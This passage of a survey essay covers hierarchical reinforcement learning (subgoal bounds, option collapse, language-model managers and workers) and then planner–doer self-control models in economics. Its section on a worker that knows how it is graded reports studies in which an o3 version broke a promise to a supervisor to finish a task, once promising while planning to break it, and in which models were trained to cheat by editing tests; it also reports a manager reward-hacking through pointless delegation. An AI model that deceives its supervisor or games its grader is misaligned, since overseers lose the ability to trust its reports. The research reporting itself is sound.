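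loss = maxₛ [V\*(s) − V_hier(s)].

Suppose first that the manager chooses at every step. For each action in each state, look for the subgoal that makes the worker produce the most similar result. If the probabilities of the resulting next states never differ by more than ε, then

loss ≤ ε · 2γR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for a single step, ignoring its sign. The difference ε is a *total variation distance*, which is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any outcome.

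The worker only has to bring about nearly the same result as the original action, even if it acts differently or misses the subgoal. A short list of features may therefore be enough, as long as there is still some subgoal that can produce each result that matters.

When the manager chooses every c steps, ε becomes a weighted average over those steps, with most of the weight on the last one. The limit is then

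loss ≤ ε · 2γR / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)].

These conditions are strict. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the values of any two policies differ by at most 200. If the manager chooses at every step and ε is 1%, the formula allows a loss of up to 198, so it guarantees almost nothing. If it chooses every ten steps, the same ε gives a limit of about 21. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.

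In the key-and-door example, suppose the manager sets one position as the subgoal every six moves. No such subgoal makes the worker end at the door with the key, so the worker's last step differs completely from the last step of that behaviour, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Nachum and colleagues turned the result into a training method. One network takes the current state and the next few actions, and predicts where the program will end up in the space of subgoals. The network that defines this space trains at the same time. Together they learn to bring the prediction close to the state that actually followed and to keep it away from states drawn at random from past experience. The features that survive are those that help to tell the results of different actions apart. The proof also requires two extra terms in the worker's reward:

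r = −D(f(s′), g) + log ρ(s′) − log P(s′ | s).

D is the distance between the new state's features f(s′) and the subgoal g. The other terms compare how common the new state is in general, ρ(s′), with how likely the worker's current policy is to reach it, P(s′ | s). The method estimates these terms from the same networks.

The tests used the simulated four-legged robot from the HIRO experiments, with corridors and movable blocks. In some tests, the robot's position was visible only in a 5-by-5-pixel image from above. Except on tasks with a simple moving point, the representation being tested was the only learned one that came close to the results with true x–y positions as subgoals. Most alternatives, including a standard image-compression network and features trained end to end on reward, made no progress.

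In one task, the robot had to push a small block through a corridor. The learned features responded much more to the block's position than to the robot's own, which suits the task because the reward depends mainly on the block. But the training method doesn't refer to the task reward. The proof concerns the worst state and behaviour, while the networks train on an average over the program's past experience. A key that the program has picked up only twice would hardly affect that average, so the learned features could still leave it out.

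### Features that predict value but not action

HIQL, the offline method described earlier, gets its subgoal features from its value function, so they contain whatever the network needs to estimate how far one state is from another. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that such features can be perfect for estimating distance and still be useless to the worker.

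In a simple example, a program on a line of whole numbers can move one step left or right. The value of a state s depends only on its distance from the goal g, |s − g|. But a worker given only this distance can't determine whether to move left or right, even when its subgoal is one step away.

They call a representation *value-sufficient* if it keeps everything about the goal that affects the value, and *action-sufficient* if it keeps everything that affects the best action. In the notation of information theory, S is the state, G the goal, Z the representation of the goal, A the best action and V the value. The amount of useful information lost for choosing actions is

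Δ = I(A; G | S, Z),

which is how much the full goal would still reveal about the best action to someone who already knew S and Z. An action-sufficient representation has Δ = 0. For one that is value-sufficient, they prove that

Δ = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term measures how much goals with the same value differ in the actions they require, and the second measures how much of that difference the representation keeps. On the line, the goals to the left and right have the same value but require opposite actions, and |s − g| keeps none of that difference.

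Hyeon and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by giving workers perfect subgoals, taken from an optimal solution, in tasks where a robot arm moves cubes. Workers that used value-based features succeeded much less often than workers whose features were trained together with their policy. A bad manager couldn't have caused the difference, because the subgoals were perfect, and neither could the value estimates, because they rose fairly reliably along the optimal path.

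One experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two cubes and a gripper, small enough to calculate exactly how much information each representation lost for choosing actions and for estimating values. Across many representations, success depended much more on the information lost for actions than on the information lost for values. A representation with only the directions to the goal did well even though it left out the distances, while one with only the exact value did badly.

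The remedy is to train the subgoal features as part of the worker's policy. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if the policy predicts the best actions almost as well as any policy could with the full goal, the features must be almost action-sufficient. The table shows success rates for a two-level system based on HIQL with each kind of feature, and for the better of two single-level methods.

| Task | Value-based features | Features trained with the worker | Best single-level method |
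|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Scene with several objects | 56% | 78% | 54% |
| Cube, from images | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| Scene, from images | 23% | 53% | 36% |

The new features helped in every row, though a single-level method still did best with two cubes. The gains were smaller on noisier recordings of the cube tasks, for example from 25% to 29% with two cubes.

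Giving the worker the full subgoal state loses no information, but it succeeded 27% of the time with two cubes and 23% with three, well below the rates for the new features. The manager then has to predict the whole state, including many details that are hard to predict and don't matter. Subgoal features therefore have to suit both the manager and the worker. Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the worker's side, and that limited recordings could weaken its guarantee.

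The worker on the line fails because it can't identify the subgoal its manager has set, whereas the worker at the locked door identifies its subgoal and meets it. Better features for choosing actions wouldn't help the worker at the door unless the manager also made getting the key a subgoal.

### Subgoals as signals

A manager trained on task reward learns which subgoals lead to reward, whether or not the worker reaches them. Its subgoals therefore need not be states the worker should actually reach, although the discussion so far has assumed they are.

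Suppose the manager in the key-and-door example can set only positions as subgoals, and the key lies between the program and a wall. If the manager sets a subgoal inside the wall, the worker passes over the key while heading towards it. The worker never arrives and its subgoal reward stays low, but the program now has the key, so the manager learns to repeat the subgoal. Nachum and colleagues allow for this in their analysis by treating a subgoal as an identifier for a behaviour to induce rather than a state to reach.

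This is the reverse of useless obedience, because the task succeeds even though the worker misses its subgoal. The arrangement depends on the worker's current habits, so it may stop working when the worker learns a different way to approach the wall. A person who inspects the subgoals will also misread what the program is about to do. And a worker that seldom reaches its subgoals gets little information about how to improve.

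*Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains the manager partly on the worker's reward, so setting a subgoal that the worker can't meet also lowers the manager's reward. This discourages such subgoals, but if the worker's reward is weighted too heavily, the manager may choose subgoals because they are easy.

The evidence for this is mixed. In some experiments the manager set subgoals inside walls, but the results don't show how often such subgoals are useful signals and how often they are errors.

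### Option collapse

All the gaps described so far arise because the worker has its own reward. An apparent fix is to train both levels on the task reward alone, as *option-critic*, a method from 2017, does. It learns a set of options, a rule for when each one stops, and a manager that chooses among them.

Nothing then keeps the two levels' jobs apart. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways the hierarchy can collapse. The options may shrink until each lasts a single step, so the manager in effect chooses every action. Or one option may take over the entire task and never stop, which leaves the manager with nothing to do. The paper illustrates the second case with a path on which the robot uses the same option in every state. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) notes that several options can also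 become nearly identical.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why options get shorter during training. Option-critic decides whether to stop an option by comparing its value with that of the best option available. The current option's value can equal the best option's value but never exceed it, so training can only make stopping more likely.

They then tested whether the length of options matters. In a four-room maze, they compared ordinary option-critic with a version that had to choose a new option after every step, and with a variant of that second version whose options took a random action 10% of the time during training. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal in tests limited to 1,000 steps, with no random actions inside the options.

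| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | New choice every step | New choice every step, with exploration inside options |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The second and third columns are almost the same, so options that last longer than one step contributed almost nothing. Adding options helped a great deal, but only because of a flaw in how each option learned. With the original settings, a single slightly good result could raise an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then never tried anything else in that state, even if the action was wrong. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*, and it affected about 60% of the states in a typical option. Adding options didn't improve any single option, but it reduced the share of states in which every option was wrong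 from 59% to 4%.

Once the options explored, a single option solved the maze faster than any larger set, so it did no harm in this task that one option could take over. The collapse to one option matters if the designers wanted separate skills to reuse elsewhere, a purpose the task reward doesn't include. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* encourages options to differ from one another, and its options were easier to reuse in new tasks.

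These results apply most directly to small mazes and option-critic's original settings. In tests with neural networks, exploration inside the options helped again, but the effect of the learned stopping rule was too variable to judge. The collapse of options into single steps remains a concern, and *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) tries to prevent it with an adaptive penalty for switching options.

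### Does the worker game its subgoal?

The worker at the locked door and the robot that steps back into the intersection it has just left both collect their reward in a way that nobody wanted. We might say that both are gaming their subgoals.

Gaming a rule usually implies some awareness of what the rule is for. An employee who hurries callers off the phone to raise the number of calls answered knows that the callers wanted help. The reinforcement-learning worker has no such information. Dietterich describes the subtask's termination condition and reward as a barrier that keeps out information about the wider task, and Dayan and Hinton's information hiding has a similar effect.

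If the key were on the direct route, the worker would make the same four moves and earn the same 0.729, but it would also collect the key, and the task would give a reward of 10. In both cases, the worker takes the direct route because it is the shortest, whether or not it serves the manager's purpose.

The word is a reasonable description of the result, and engineers often use it that way. Zhang similarly lists "reward hacking" among the effects of badly designed rewards. But as an explanation, the word suggests the wrong remedy. Someone who knowingly exploits a loophole may look for another when it closes, so closing loopholes one at a time is a losing approach. The worker at the door isn't looking for loopholes, and one better subgoal is enough to make it fetch the key. It may still run into other loopholes, such as the toll gate, but only when they lie on the shortest or easiest way to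 earn its reward.

All the failures in these experiments and worked examples can occur without the worker knowing its manager's intent. "Gaming" would be a fair description if a worker could represent what its manager was trying to achieve, predicted that a route would defeat that aim, and took the route anyway for its subgoal reward. Giving a worker some task reward isn't enough to give it this understanding, because it can learn from the sum of two rewards without representing what either is for.

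## Language-model agents that plan subgoals and carry them out

A language model can write a subgoal as a sentence, which can express things that a position or an image leaves out. In the locked-door maze, the manager could write "go to the door and bring the key, because the door is locked". It might not even have to mention the key, since a capable worker told to get someone through a locked door can work out that it needs one. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that coordinate other models, lists what a manager gives each worker: a role, an underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context or prompt for the subtask. The manager can therefore share any amount of the wider purpose with the worker, which Dayan and Hinton's information hiding ruled out.

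The drawback is that success is harder to check. HIRO could score its worker by subtracting one position from another, but no such formula shows whether a worker has found the most reliable supplier. A person or another model has to judge, perhaps using only the worker's own report. One way to avoid this problem is to give the worker no subgoal reward.

### HiPER: one model at both levels

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to agents that do simulated household chores or shop on a simulated website, entirely through text. One chore is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. An ordinary single-level agent may go to the cabinet before picking up the cup.

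HiPER uses one language model for both levels. At every turn, the model reads a description of the situation and its previous subgoal, then writes three things in this order:

1. It writes KEEP or SWITCH, to continue with the old subgoal or replace it.
2. It writes the subgoal, which it copies out if it chose KEEP and composes afresh if it chose SWITCH.
3. It writes an action, such as opening a cabinet.

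The planner and executor in Peng and colleagues' work correspond to the manager and worker. The model writes the subgoal before the action, so the subgoal can influence the action. The worker reads the same prompt as the manager, so no information is hidden from it.

All the credit comes from the task reward. HiPER estimates two values, both of which are predictions of future task reward. V_high(s) is the value of state s when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is its value while the model pursues subgoal o. The basic learning signals are:

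subgoal: R + γⁿ V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

action: r + γ V_low(s₊₁, o) − V_low(s, o)

switch: (q − β) [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

In the first line, R is the discounted task reward from the n turns the subgoal lasted, and s′ is the state when it ended. In the second, r is the reward for a single turn and s₊₁ is the next state. If the subgoal ends there, V_high(s₊₁) replaces V_low(s₊₁, o), and this links the two levels. In the third, o is the old subgoal, q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability the model gave to SWITCH.

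Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of finishing the chore. It chooses the subgoal "clean the cup", which raises the chance to 60%, and its next three actions change it to 55%, 70% and 80%. With no discounting and no reward yet, the signal for the subgoal is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The signals for the actions are −0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. (The full method also gives each decision a share of the signals that follow it, so the first action gets some credit for what it made possible.)

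The cup is now clean, so keeping the old subgoal might be worth only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for choosing a new one. If the model gives SWITCH a probability of 25% and then switches, the signal is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which makes switching more likely next time. If it keeps the old subgoal, the signal is −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05, which makes keeping it less likely.

An action earns the same credit whether or not it serves the stated subgoal. A worker therefore gains nothing by following a subgoal that doesn't help with the task, but it isn't required to follow a helpful one either. In principle, the subgoals could lose their meaning. Peng and colleagues found that they stayed meaningful, probably because a language model starts out with the ordinary meanings of words, whereas Dayan and Hinton's commands meant nothing until the workers had learned them.

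Unlike option-critic's options, HiPER's subgoals didn't shrink to single steps. The model switched subgoals often early in training but later kept each one for several turns. The switching formula may help explain this, because a good current subgoal can have a higher value than V_high, which is an average over the subgoals the model might choose next. Option-critic instead uses the value of the best option.

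### How much the hierarchy adds

The table shows success rates for the same language model at two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are standard single-level training methods. GiGPO, the strongest earlier method, assigns credit to individual steps as well as to whole attempts.

| Training | Chores, 1.5B | Chores, 7B | Shopping, 1.5B | Shopping, 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
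| None | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER's lead was larger on some chores with several dependent stages. When the smaller model had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 91% of the time with HiPER, 76% with GiGPO and 56% with PPO. Across all chores, the larger model passed 80% success after about 50 training steps with HiPER and about 140 with PPO or GRPO.

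Peng and colleagues also trained the smaller model with the other methods while making it write out subgoals in HiPER's format. Before training, the format lowered the model's success on chores from 8.3% to 2.9%. After training, PPO reached 81.3% with the format, 13 points more than without it. HiPER scored another 14 points higher, so roughly half of its advantage over PPO came from writing out subgoals and half from how it assigned credit. GiGPO reached 91.1% with the format, only four points below HiPER. With three training runs per method, a difference that small could be partly chance.

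### Rewarding a manager for delegating

In HiPER, the manager and worker change together because they are the same network. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes a manager that learns by reinforcement learning to divide tasks among workers running in parallel. The workers run on saved earlier versions of the model, which stay frozen while the manager learns. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, the manager can direct up to 100 workers on one task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) found no other industrial system whose makers had explicitly disclosed training the manager this way.

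Moonshot froze the workers because the final answer is a poor guide to how well each one did. It can be right even if some workers did badly, or wrong even if most did well. Freezing them also keeps the behaviour a subgoal produces much the same throughout training, so the manager's experience doesn't go out of date as it did in HIRO.

The manager's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

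The last term, r_perf, is the task reward and depends on the quality of the final answer. The manager earns r_parallel for creating workers and r_finish when workers complete their subtasks. Moonshot added r_parallel because managers often settled into doing all the work themselves, a pattern the report calls "serial collapse".

But a manager can also collect r_parallel by starting many workers without dividing the task in any useful way. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. The description is general, so it's unclear how often this happened, but the reward clearly doesn't depend on whether delegation helps. Here it is the manager that exploits a badly chosen reward, while its workers may do exactly what it asks.

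The r_finish term is meant to prevent this, since a manager gets less reward for subtasks its workers can't complete, but it doesn't rule out subtasks that are easy and pointless. A manager that needs the populations of three cities could set twenty workers to look up the same three numbers, and all twenty would finish. As a stronger safeguard, Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the task reward counts. The extra rewards get the manager to try delegating, and the task reward then determines whether it continues.

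Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured in *critical steps*, which for each stage are the manager's own steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the manager takes one step to start three workers that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 steps would reduce this to 21. The survey describes the measure as penalising fake parallelism, but it does so only in part. Ten extra workers that each take five pointless steps alongside the others would leave the total at 41, so the manager would not be penalised for using them.

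A later system, *E³-Orch* (2026), penalizes the manager for the resources that execution uses. It also trains only the manager, and rewards it for task performance and for well-formed plans that its workers can execute.

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with its workers and 60.6% alone on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. On WideSearch, which tests the gathering of many separate facts, workers raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given score in as little as a quarter of the time. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping the manager's memory uncluttered. Each worker keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant results, much as Dayan and Hinton's managers didn't see how their commands were carried out. Without workers, Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9% on BrowseComp by discarding its old history when it ran out of room. These comparisons don't show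 how much the training in delegation added, because they don't include a manager without that training using the same workers.

### Steering a model from the inside

A manager can direct a worker without stating subgoals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) built one that changes the worker's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network computes its next action.

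Their workers were similar to language models, but predicted the next action in a sequence instead of the next word. They learned from recordings of agents that moved through a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot to visit coloured places in a certain order. The recordings included no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading, but in the grid version, a simple classifier could still identify the current destination from the trained network's activations.

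Kobayashi and colleagues next tested whether they could change the destination. At a layer near the middle of the network, they replaced the activations e with e + Ue, where U is a matrix trained for one destination. Applying these matrices one after another made the worker visit the corresponding destinations in that order, including in longer sequences and combinations that it hadn't seen in training.

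They then trained a manager, the *metacontroller*, to produce such matrices without labels. It generates a short code z, from which another network computes U, and updates the code at each step:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code. If βₜ is near 0, the manager keeps the old code, and if it is near 1, the manager switches to the new one, much like KEEP and SWITCH in HiPER. The manager learned to predict the recorded actions while putting as little information as possible into its codes. During this stage it had access to the whole recording, including later steps. βₜ settled close to 0 or 1, and the manager switched codes when the recorded agent changed destination, though nobody had marked those moments.

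In the final stage, reinforcement learning trained a new policy to choose the codes using only past information. The program earned a single reward for correctly visiting an entire new sequence of places. When the worker chose its own actions, it had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, so standard training failed. Training the choice of codes reached a high success rate. A version that chose a new code at every step also began with a fairly high success rate, but it did not improve. Besides knowing useful movements, the program therefore needed to continue each one for a while, which made it easier to learn which choices had led to the reward.

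Freezing the worker mattered here too. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both levels together on the recordings, the manager usually switched once at the start and never again, and reinforcement learning then failed. Unlike HIRO's worker on the harder navigation tasks, this worker could already make the movements it needed and only had to combine them in new ways.

This worker gets no subgoal reward and has no instruction to misread. The manager can still choose a code that leads to the wrong place. People can't read a code as they can a sentence, although Kobayashi and colleagues could match codes to destinations. They suggest trying the method on language models but caution that their tasks were simple and carefully controlled.

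### A worker that knows how it is graded

A worker that understands why its manager set a subgoal may not pursue that purpose, especially if it also understands how its work will be graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what language models do when a task's purpose conflicts with how it is graded. They tested single models, not manager–worker pairs, so their results are only indirect evidence about workers.

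A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, the worker in the locked-door maze isn't reward-seeking, because it doesn't represent the process that gives the reward.

Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and developers who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that the developers agreed with it. Putting the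 preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might recognise this as a test.

They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

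| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the task finished |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that the grader rewards finishing, its rate was 87%, close to the rate before it had learned anything from the documents, so this belief didn't make it much less honest than usual. The rate changed far more, falling to 9%, when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. On harmless choices of coding style, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while the balance between users, developers and the law changed comparatively little.

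In one example, which the team chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, then made the promise while planning to break it. This comes close to gaming in the full sense, because the model represented what its developers wanted and knowingly acted against it for a grade.

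A manager that explains its reasons could therefore help a worker that only lacked information, as at the locked door, without changing the behaviour of one that follows the grader. A language-model worker trained on a judge's verdicts might use its understanding of the subgoal to work out what the judge would accept. Freezing the workers, as Moonshot did, stops them from learning this while the manager trains, but they keep any such tendency from earlier training.

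The size of the risk is uncertain because the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and because models can differ a great deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

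## How a planner governs a doer

The worker at the locked door pursued whatever its manager rewarded. A doer is harder to direct because the pleasure of consuming now already rewards it. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the planner can reduce that pleasure or limit the doer's choices, and both methods have drawbacks.

### One planner and many doers

The model divides a life into periods numbered 1 to T. Each period has its own doer, which decides how much to consume in that period, cₜ, and gets utility Zₜ from it. Later periods don't matter to it at all. A single planner lasts from the first period to the last. The planner consumes nothing, and its welfare depends entirely on the doers' utilities:

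V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T).

In the Nobel lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler takes the simplest case, in which V is the sum of these utilities.

All the doers draw on the same lifetime wealth, and each gets more utility from consuming more. Without control, the first doer would spend everything it could, including whatever it could borrow against future income. The planner prefers to spread consumption across the doers, because an extra meal adds less utility for a doer that has already eaten well than for one that has nothing.

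The economist Robert Strotz had already explained such behaviour in 1956 as a disagreement between selves at different times. For example, a person plans at 30 to start saving at 35, then drops the plan at 35. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017) emphasises that the planner and doer instead disagree at the same moment. The planner–doer model can therefore include the effort of resisting a temptation. In this model, the person also chooses how much self-control to exert, whereas in Strotz's model the degree of self-control follows from a fixed way of discounting the future.

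### What guilt costs

The doer's utility, Zₜ, depends on its consumption, cₜ, and on a parameter, θₜ, that the planner can change. Thaler and Shefrin called θₜ a preference modification parameter. Thaler's Nobel lecture describes this tool as something resembling guilt, and Shefrin now calls the parameter willpower. Without guilt, the doer's utility keeps rising as it consumes more, but guilt makes utility peak and then fall, so the doer stops at the peak even if more is available. More guilt moves the peak to a lower level of consumption and also reduces the doer's maximum utility.

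If we ignore interest, the planner's problem is to choose θ₁ to θ_T so as to

maximise V(Z₁(c₁, θ₁), …, Z_T(c_T, θ_T)), subject to c₁ + … + c_T = lifetime wealth,

where each cₜ is the amount at which that period's doer stops. A little more guilt in period t lowers the utility of the present doer and leaves more for later ones. When V is a sum, it stops paying at the point where

(fall in Zₜ) / (fall in cₜ) = λ.

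The left side is the utility the present doer loses for each unit it saves, and λ is the utility that later doers gain from that unit.

A formula from Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, makes it possible to work an example. It gives the doer's utility when guilt is just strong enough to stop it at c. One simple case is

Z = ln c − k(m − c)²,

where m is the most the doer could consume and k sets the cost of restraint. Each further unit of restraint costs more than the one before, which Shefrin also assumes.

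Suppose a person has 10 units of wealth for two periods, and k is 0.05. The second doer can spend whatever remains, so it needs no guilt. If restraint caused the first doer no guilt, the planner would give each doer 5 units. Because it does, the planner does best to let the first doer consume 7.44 and leave 2.56 for the second. At that point, saving a little more would lower the first doer's utility by 0.39 per unit saved and raise the second doer's by the same amount. About a third of the first doer's loss would come from consuming less, and the rest from feeling guiltier.

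This person spends far more in the first period than the planner would like, but the planner hasn't made a mistake, because any further restraint would do more harm than good.

### What rules can do

A rule limits the doer's options before the doer chooses. In the same example, suppose the planner can lock away 5 units until the second period. The first doer then spends the 5 units it can reach, and the planner doesn't need guilt to keep it from spending more. Total utility is 3.22, compared with 2.62 when the planner relies on guilt.

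Even a loose rule can produce higher total utility than guilt. If the planner locks away only 2 units, the first doer spends 8, more than the 7.44 it spent under guilt. Total utility is still higher, at 2.77, because guilt doesn't reduce the doer's enjoyment of those 8 units.

Thaler's classic case of a rule is Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Putting the cashews in the pantry was a milder version, and Thaler suggests that he might have had to flush more tempting nuts down the toilet. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists everyday examples, such as savings clubs that hold people's money until Christmas, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, and not keeping alcohol at home.

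Some of these rules have outside enforcement. Others, such as "don't dip into capital", work only if they have become habits, and Shefrin notes that people can't make every rule a habit. Rules are also inflexible. A person who has locked away half of their wealth may badly need it if the roof falls in during the first period. Thaler therefore expects people to use a mixture of rules and guilt.

Many of the rules people manage to keep depend on how they label their money. Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, divide a household's wealth into current income, current assets and future income. They assume that the temptation to spend is strongest for current income and weakest for future income. A saver in a standard economic model would value a pound equally in all three.

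Shefrin adds an entry fee, a fixed loss of utility from starting to spend out of a protected account. The fee discourages people from touching the account, but once they have incurred it, they have no reason to stop at a small amount. A credit card gives access to future income, so the model predicts that people will either pay off the whole balance or borrow a substantial sum, and won't deliberately leave a balance of one dollar. Those who find restraint very hard may do better to cut up the card.

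These accounts can also explain why some people keep savings while paying a much higher interest rate on credit card debt. Using the savings to clear the debt would save money, but a person with weak self-control might soon run the debt up again and have no savings left.

### A doughnut today and kale tomorrow

Thaler and Shefrin's doer chooses how much to consume in a single period. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, where one action can affect rewards many steps later. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking "system 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "system 2". In this model, system 1 is impulsive and corresponds to the doer, while system 2 is patient and corresponds to the planner. Each has its own reward function, r₁ or r₂, and its own discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂, with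 γ₁ smaller than γ₂.

The person's actual choice maximises the patient system's reward minus a control cost. This cost is proportional to what the impulsive system gives up. For a single choice, an action a is worth

r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a₁) − r₁(a)],

where a₁ is the action that the impulsive system would choose, and ψ, the cost parameter, measures how hard the person finds it to overrule an impulse.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter who can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. The impulsive system's reward is 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the kale. The patient system's reward is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the kale. If the dieter eats the snack now, the doughnut is worth −1, with no control cost because the impulsive system would choose it anyway. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, where ψ is the control cost of choosing it, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2.

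Now suppose the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow. The patient system discounts its rewards by γ₂, so the doughnut is worth −γ₂. The impulsive system discounts the lost doughnut by γ₁, so the kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁. The person chooses kale if

ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁.

This limit is 3.6 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. A person whose cost parameter is 3 falls between the two limits, as the table shows.

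| When the person will eat | Value of kale | Value of doughnut | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Now | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 | Doughnut |
| Tomorrow | 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6 | −0.9 | Kale |

This person eats the doughnut today and, if possible, commits to eating kale tomorrow. Just having kale in the fridge won't help, because by tomorrow lunchtime the values will again be −2 and −1, and the person will eat another doughnut. Peysakhovich points out that someone like this wouldn't pay to have kale as an extra option, but would pay to have the doughnut removed.

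The person changes their mind because the two discount factors differ. If they were equal, both limits would be 2 and the person would choose the same snack for today and tomorrow, although the two systems would still disagree about which was better. At the other extreme, Thaler and Shefrin's doer cares nothing about later periods, so γ₁ = 0. Choosing kale for tomorrow would then have no control cost, so everyone in the example would choose it, however weak their self-control was at the table.

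### Self-control over many steps

When a choice has later consequences, its control cost depends on what the impulsive system expects to happen next. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities.

A *naive* impulsive system expects to get its way from the next step onward. Let Q₁(s, a) be its value for taking action a in state s and then always following its own preferences. The patient system's reward for the step, after the control cost, is

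r₂(s, a) − ψ[Q₁(s, a₁) − Q₁(s, a)].

This is an ordinary reward for a single step, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can find the best policy once they have worked out Q₁.

A *sophisticated* impulsive system expects the person to follow the policy they will in fact follow, π. If V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' values and π₁ is the policy the impulsive system would prefer, the person maximises

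V₂(s, π) − ψ[V₁(s, π₁) − V₁(s, π)].

The term V₁(s, π₁) is the most that the impulsive system could get from state s. It is the same whatever policy the person follows, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. That leaves the *compromise objective*,

V₂(s, π) + ψV₁(s, π).

Rewards in the near future count in both terms, but distant rewards count almost only in the first, because the second term's smaller discount factor shrinks them to nearly nothing. The person therefore plans patiently for next year but compromises on immediate choices, such as what to have for lunch. Peysakhovich relates this version to Thaler and Shefrin's planner, who acts only by changing the doer's utility function and then lets the doer choose.

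Suppose a person has two chances to stop before getting a doughnut and is certain to stop at the second. A sophisticated impulsive system doesn't expect to get the doughnut, so stopping at the first chance has no control cost. A naive one expects it, so stopping at the first chance has a control cost.

Peysakhovich then placed a doughnut and a kale smoothie on a grid and calculated how a person would walk through it. The discount factors were 0.6 and 0.99, and the cost parameter was 5, well above 2, the limit for refusing a doughnut within reach. Refusing is easier from further away. Giving up a doughnut four moves away costs 5 × 0.6³ = 1.08, while the patient system gains almost 2 points by getting kale instead, if the kale isn't too far away.

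In both versions, a person who started far enough from the doughnut took a detour to the kale, while one who started close to the doughnut ate it. The impulsive system alone would have gone to the doughnut, and the patient system alone would have taken the shortest path to the kale. The detour is a form of commitment, because it keeps the person away from places where they would give in. It was much wider in the naive version, where every move that passes up a nearby doughnut has a control cost.

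Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible, but which version better describes people is an open question. The difference between the routes suggests a way to test this.

### Are there really two selves?

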